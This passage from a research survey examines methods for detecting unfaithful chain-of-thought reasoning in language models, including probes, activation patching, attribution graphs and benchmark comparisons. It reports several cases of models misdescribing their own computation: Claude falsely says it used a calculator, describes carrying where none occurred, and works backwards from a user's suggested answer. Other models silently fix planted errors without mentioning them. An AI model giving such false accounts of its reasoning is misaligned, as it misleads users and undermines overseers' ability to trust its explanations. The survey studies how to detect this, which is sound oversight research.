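The researchers scored each method by its *AUROC*, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen unfaithful chain a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On correct answers, the three best automatic measures scored 0.63 to 0.67. On incorrect answers, no automatic measure was detectably better than chance. GPT-4o mini, a language model used as a judge, did better on both, scoring 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on incorrect ones.

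The moderate success on correct answers needs a large qualification, because two of the three measures worked only in reverse. One of them removes each of the $T$ steps of a chain $C$ in turn and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer $a$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a\mid C)-P(a\mid C\text{ without step }i)\big|.$$

A high value should indicate faithful reasoning, since the answer depends on the steps. But among correct answers, the average was 0.23 for faithful chains and 0.41 for unfaithful ones. Used as intended, the measure had an AUROC of 0.33, worse than guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while one that has only constructed an argument for a given answer cannot. If so, the measure has the same ambiguity as the editing experiments, and treating every repair as a sign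 of unfaithfulness will penalise models that really solved the problem.

The judge performed better on correct answers, whereas Sun and colleagues found that judges often overlook flaws when the answer is right. Both findings can be true because Sun and colleagues counted how many flawed solutions a judge rejected, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A judge that passed every solution could still have a high AUROC if it gave slightly lower scores to the unfaithful ones. Sun and colleagues also tested for invalid reasoning, not unfaithful reasoning.

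All these scores depend on the annotators' labels. The annotators probably knew which answers were correct, which may have affected their judgment, and they couldn't observe how the models had produced the answers. The hinted maths problems provide a partial check because their labels are based on changes in the model's answer rather than on annotators' judgment. The step-removal measure ran opposite to the labels on those problems too. But the solutions labelled genuine all came from problems that the models could solve without a hint, where a missing step should matter less. Testing the labels properly would require evidence of what happened inside the models.

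## Evidence from inside the model: probes, patching and circuit tracing

Anyone who has a language model's files can run the model and record every number it computes. These records are evidence about how the model reached an answer, independent of what it wrote. Meteorologists get similar evidence from process-oriented diagnostics, which use quantities with known names and units, such as simulated wind speed. A language model's numbers come without these labels, so researchers first have to work out what they represent.

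### A classifier that recognised horses by a tag

Researchers looked inside image classifiers before they looked inside language models. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two programs that name the objects in photographs. Both scored very well on a standard collection of 9,963 images, including those of horses.

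To see what two programs relied on to recognize horses in photos, researchers divided each program's score for "horse" among the pixels of the image, so that the shares added up to the score. For one program, a neural network, the pixels with the largest shares were on the horse and its rider. For the other, an older type of classifier, they were in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a previously unnoticed tag naming their source.

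Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited some images to check whether the tag mattered. Cutting it out of horse photos clearly weakened the older classifier's prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers padded the edges of non-square ones, and it recognised some aeroplanes by this padding, which was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they inspected the pixel maps by eye and found it only when a program sorted the maps into groups.

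### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers, its activations. The list passes through a series of layers (24 in one small Qwen model), and each layer adds to the numbers in it. Some components bring in information from earlier tokens, and others process what is already there. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

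A probe reads a property from these activations. The simplest kind calculates

$$s=w\cdot h+b,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A high $s$ means that the property is probably present. Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ to fit labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones.

Suppose a user mentions that an expert chose B, and the model chooses B without mentioning the expert. The hint may have changed the model's answer, or the model might have chosen B anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to distinguish these two cases in three small models. They labelled each case by asking the same question without the hint. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning distinguished the cases better than GPT-5 nano, a language model that read the whole text. Probes applied before the reasoning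 began predicted whether the hint would change the answer about as well as GPT-5 nano could tell afterwards.

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In two of the three models, another probe identified the hinted option with more than 86% accuracy. It remained accurate even when the model had not followed the hint.

A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the property it is meant to detect. A hint is more likely to change an answer when the model is unsure, so a probe for the influence of hints may partly detect uncertainty. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues checked this in a similar task, where a user gave an opinion about a moral dilemma and the model might or might not defer to it. A score based only on the model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.83, about as good as their best methods. The first probe that Sun and colleagues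 trained on judges may have had a similar weakness.

Probes may also fail on cases unlike their training examples. Angdembay and colleagues trained linear probes on chains of thought that annotators had labelled faithful or unfaithful. The probes worked on incorrect answers in Llama-3.1-8B and on correct answers in Qwen-2.5-7B. They found no signal common to both kinds of answer. They also trained probes on examples that were easier to produce, by telling models to pick an answer first and then justify it. These probes did not detect the unfaithful reasoning that annotators had labelled, but probes trained on answers that a hint had changed sometimes did.

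### Patching and attribution graphs

Activation patching tests whether activations affect the output. A model that correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and recalled the capital of Texas, or it may simply associate Dallas with Austin. A researcher can run the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, copy some of the activations from that run into the Dallas run, and see whether the answer changes to Sacramento. If it does, the copied activations carried information about the state, and the model used it.

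Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did a more precise version of this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A model's artificial neurons are hard to interpret individually because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a *replacement model*, which imitates part of the original using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

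An *attribution graph* shows which features influence which others, and which influence the answer, for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. Researchers remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings to get a diagram of the main steps. For the Dallas prompt, the diagram led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

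The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude used the intermediate step. Some of their other checks are weaker, because their method of changing features guarantees that certain other features will respond as the graph predicts. They rely most on changes in the final output, which the method does not guarantee.

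The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Claude used a two-step inference and a shortcut at the same time, and both gave the right answer. Such parallel routes are common in these graphs, and they make it harder to classify a correct answer as soundly or wrongly reasoned. They also complicate patching, because if changing one route has no effect, the other may have produced the answer on its own.

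### Adding 36 and 59

A graph of this kind revealed that Claude's account of how it adds 36 and 59 was false. In one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95. The graph shows nothing like the carrying that Claude described.

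Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. It learns to add by whatever method training happens to favour, so its explanations need not describe how it adds.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that isn't obviously about arithmetic. One example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude has to predict the year, 1995. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Claude therefore has a general way to find the last digit of a sum, rather than just a memorised answer to 36 + 59.

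### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In another set of examples, Claude had to calculate a quantity and multiply it by five. Lindsey and colleagues compared an easy quantity, the square root of 0.64, with one that Claude can't calculate directly, the cosine of 23,423:

| Problem | What Claude wrote | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | The correct root | Claude finds the square root of 64 |
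| Cosine of 23,423 | It used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423, and the user got 4 as the final answer | The cosine is 0.8 | Claude divides 4 by 5 to get 0.8 |

Claude had no calculator, so the second explanation is false regardless of what the model computed internally. Barez and colleagues use the third case as their example of rationalisation. The true cosine is about 0.76 if 23,423 is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees. The user's answer of 4 could still be correct, for example if the problem used degrees and asked for the result rounded down, since 5 × 0.92 is 4.6.

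Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made Claude less likely to write 0.8. When the team changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning in the cosine problem always arrived at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, Claude always found 8 as the root of 64 and reached the correct result.

This last test uses only the text, not the model's internals, but it already shows that the suggestion determines the answer to one problem and not the other. The graph adds the route from the suggestion to the answer, which would matter more if the evaluator didn't know which part of the prompt to vary. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had a clear guess about what they would find. Their graph also doesn't explain why Claude used the suggestion, because the method takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws on.

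The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The examples show that a model can reason backwards from a hint, but not how often it does so. A graph that shows no calculation, like the one for the cosine problem without a hint, is also weak evidence that the model did none.

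Others have tried to replace the expert who reads the graph with a program. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained a classifier on the structure of graphs for correct and incorrect reasoning steps, and found that it strongly predicts errors. Changing individual features the analysis identified also corrected some faulty reasoning. But the patterns that signal errors differed greatly between kinds of task, so an evaluator would need labelled errors from each kind. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) tests for faithfulness instead, by comparing the written reasoning behind a single answer with evidence from the model's computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks the written reasoning and the computation from step to step, and reports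 that they develop more similarly when the reasoning is faithful, particularly near the end.

### Patching the written reasoning

Patching can also test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning as a whole. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) reports a pilot study of this with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. One of the prompts contains the problem (23 + 17) × 3, the working (23 + 17 = 40, 40 × 3 = 120) and the answer 120. A second version leaves out the working. The researchers ran the model on the first version but replaced its activations at the tokens of the working with activations from the second.

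Let $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ be the resulting fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability. Any patch might disturb the model, so they also patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the working, which gives $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$. Either value counts as zero if the answer becomes more likely. Their measure of how much the answer depends on the reasoning is

$$\text{CMI}=\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}}-\Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}}+\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}},$$

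short for *CoT-mediated influence*. They call $1-\text{CMI}$ the *bypass score*. For example, if patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 3 and the control patch lowers it by 1, the CMI is 2/4, or 0.5.

The main test had eight items, and these were the results, averaged over the model's layers:

| Question | Answer in the prompt | CMI |
|---|---|---|
| (23 + 17) × 3 | 120 | 0.08 |
| (15 − 7) × 4 | 32 | 0.00 |
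| (9 + 8) × 2 | 38 (wrong) | 0.13 |
| Alice is older than Bob, who is older than Carol. Who is oldest? | Alice | 0.37 |
| The same question | Bob (wrong) | 0.56 |
| A puzzle about three mislabelled boxes of fruit | The correct labels | 0.00 |
| Paris is the capital of which country? | France | 0.00 |
| The same question | Paraguay (wrong) | 0.00 |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that answers usually bypass the written reasoning, at least in this small sample. But the CMI can be zero even when the answer depends on that reasoning. If patching the reasoning lowers the answer's log-probability by 3 and the control patch lowers it by 4, the CMI is zero, even though patching the reasoning makes the answer about 20 times less likely. The control patches did have large effects on the fruit puzzle and the Paraguay item. Averaging over layers also hides some dependence. For (23 + 17) × 3,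 the CMI reached 1, the maximum, in some layers.

The measurement may be flawed. Before any patching, the model gave "France" a log-probability of −12.3, or about one chance in 220,000, right after text stating that Paris is the capital of France. That answer should be likely even for a very small model. The published prompts already end with the answer, so the program may have measured how likely the model was to repeat it.

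The researchers also wrote the reasoning themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would bypass its own reasoning. A low score isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a model can recall the capital of France without a written argument. The highest-scoring answer, that Bob is the oldest because he is between Alice and Carol, was wrong because it depended on that reasoning.

### Recovering from an error without mentioning it

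Sometimes a chain of thought reaches the wrong result and the model gives the right answer anyway. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, produced such cases by planting arithmetic errors. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers started the model's reasoning with the claim that 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued and concluded that Janet makes $20. Then, in its reply to the user, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning the change.

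This happened often in three models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Phan and colleagues considered two simple explanations. The models might have memorised the answers to these public problems, but the three R1 models still recovered more than 68% of the time on newly written ones. Or they might have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem afresh. To test that, the researchers hid the question while the model wrote its reply, or made the reply begin with the words "Based on my thinking above". The percentages of school arithmetic problems with a wrong conclusion in the reasoning and a correct final answer were:

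| Model | Planted error | Question hidden | Reply refers to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| R1-8B | 55 | 41 | 32 |
| R1-14B | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| R1-32B | 74 | 67 | 63 |

Phan and colleagues infer that the models detect the error internally. But hiding the question doesn't rule out that the models recalculate the answer, because the reasoning still includes the 16 eggs and the three and then four that Janet uses. A model that redoes each sum as it writes the reply would recover without detecting the error.

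They also compared activations during the reply in runs with and without a planted error, all ending in the right answer. A probe could tell the two kinds of run apart almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the preceding text was different. The researchers respond that runs with a planted error also differ internally according to whether the model recovered. But runs where the model recovered end in different answers from runs where it didn't, which could explain the difference.

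Their better evidence comes from *steering*, which means changing the model's activations. They subtracted the average activations in runs without errors from the average in runs with errors, then added the difference to the model's activations in other tasks. This made the models about five percentage points better at finding mistakes in competition solutions, and subtracting the difference made them worse. On school arithmetic with planted errors, adding the difference raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The activations they found therefore influence how a model handles errors.

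Steering may make the model more doubtful in general rather than better at recognising errors. The words most closely associated with this direction include "Wait", "Nope" and "But actually", and steering made Qwen3-4B slightly worse at accepting correct solutions. On ordinary maths tests, steering had a small effect that was not always positive. For example, R1-14B's score on school arithmetic fell from 71.3% to 70.3%.

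When no errors were planted, models rarely reached a wrong conclusion in their chain of thought and then gave the right answer. No model did so on more than 1.9% of problems. In such cases, whether the reasoning is judged valid can depend on whether the evaluator grades the chain of thought or the reply. For the $18 answer to the Janet problem, the chain of thought is invalid, but the reply gives a valid argument.

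### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

Looking inside a model is worthwhile only if it reveals more than reading the text does. Ivanova and colleagues built a benchmark of nine tasks, most of them using Qwen3-32B, to test whether it does. They compared three kinds of probe against GPT-5.2 reading the chain of thought and against a simple program that only counted words. They also tested each method on material unlike its training examples, so that it couldn't rely on accidental features of those examples.

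One task is close to the subject of detecting wrongly reasoned correct answers. The model is told that a Stanford professor favours a particular option, and each method has to decide whether the model deferred to the professor or reached the same answer independently. In an earlier version the professor was sometimes wrong, and GPT-5.2 could do very well just by checking whether the answer was correct. The researchers therefore made the hint always point to the right answer. (Their account of the data isn't consistent on this, because it also describes the training set as moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answers.)

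The score is the share of deferring answers that the method catches, multiplied by the share of independent answers that it passes. Guessing gives 0.25. Three of the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Questions like the training set | Questions about everyday physics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Probe that reads activations at every token | 0.60 | 0.67 |

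Reading the text worked best on familiar questions, but the probe worked best on new ones. The physics set has only 20 questions, so the ranking could easily change with a different set.

No method was best on every task. Probes predicted whether a model was about to stop reasoning with an AUROC above 0.9 on unfamiliar material, while GPT-5.2 predicted a stop almost every time. GPT-5.2 was better than most probes at detecting whether a chain of thought was unusually long for its question. Every method was close to chance on unfamiliar material at predicting how the reasoning would affect the model's stated confidence. Averaged across the seven main tasks, word counts did about as well as the best probe, so access to the activations was not a consistent advantage.

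The professor task also provides no certain label for whether a particular correct answer depended on the hint, and better methods can't remove this limit. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it. Half of its correct answers with the hint would probably have been correct anyway, but nobody can tell which ones. Ivanova and colleagues adjust their scores for this, but an evaluator still can't check a verdict on a single answer with certainty.

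### Access to the model and a standard to judge it by

Most of these methods require the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their main models, so outside evaluators can usually study only open models. The probing, patching and steering experiments by Mirtaheri and Belkin, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, Phan and colleagues, and Ivanova and colleagues all used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues could examine Claude 3.5 Haiku because they work at Anthropic, but it was the company's lightweight model, released in October 2024. The results may not carry over to the much more capable models of late 2026.

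Even with full access to a model's internals, an evaluator needs a standard for judging the mechanism. Arithmetic provides one, because an evaluator can prove that Claude's method of addition works. A test that accepted only the method taught in school would wrongly reject it.

Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and abnormal liver results, and asked Claude which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. In the graph of Claude's internal steps, the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated features for its other signs. A doctor would recognise this as a sensible way to choose the question. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits the main alternative diagnosis, a gallbladder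 or bile duct problem.

Another patient had tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain. That is a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. The graph contained features for both conditions, but the ones for a blocked artery received only weak input from the patient's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had compared the two diagnoses or just associated heart trouble with chest pain.
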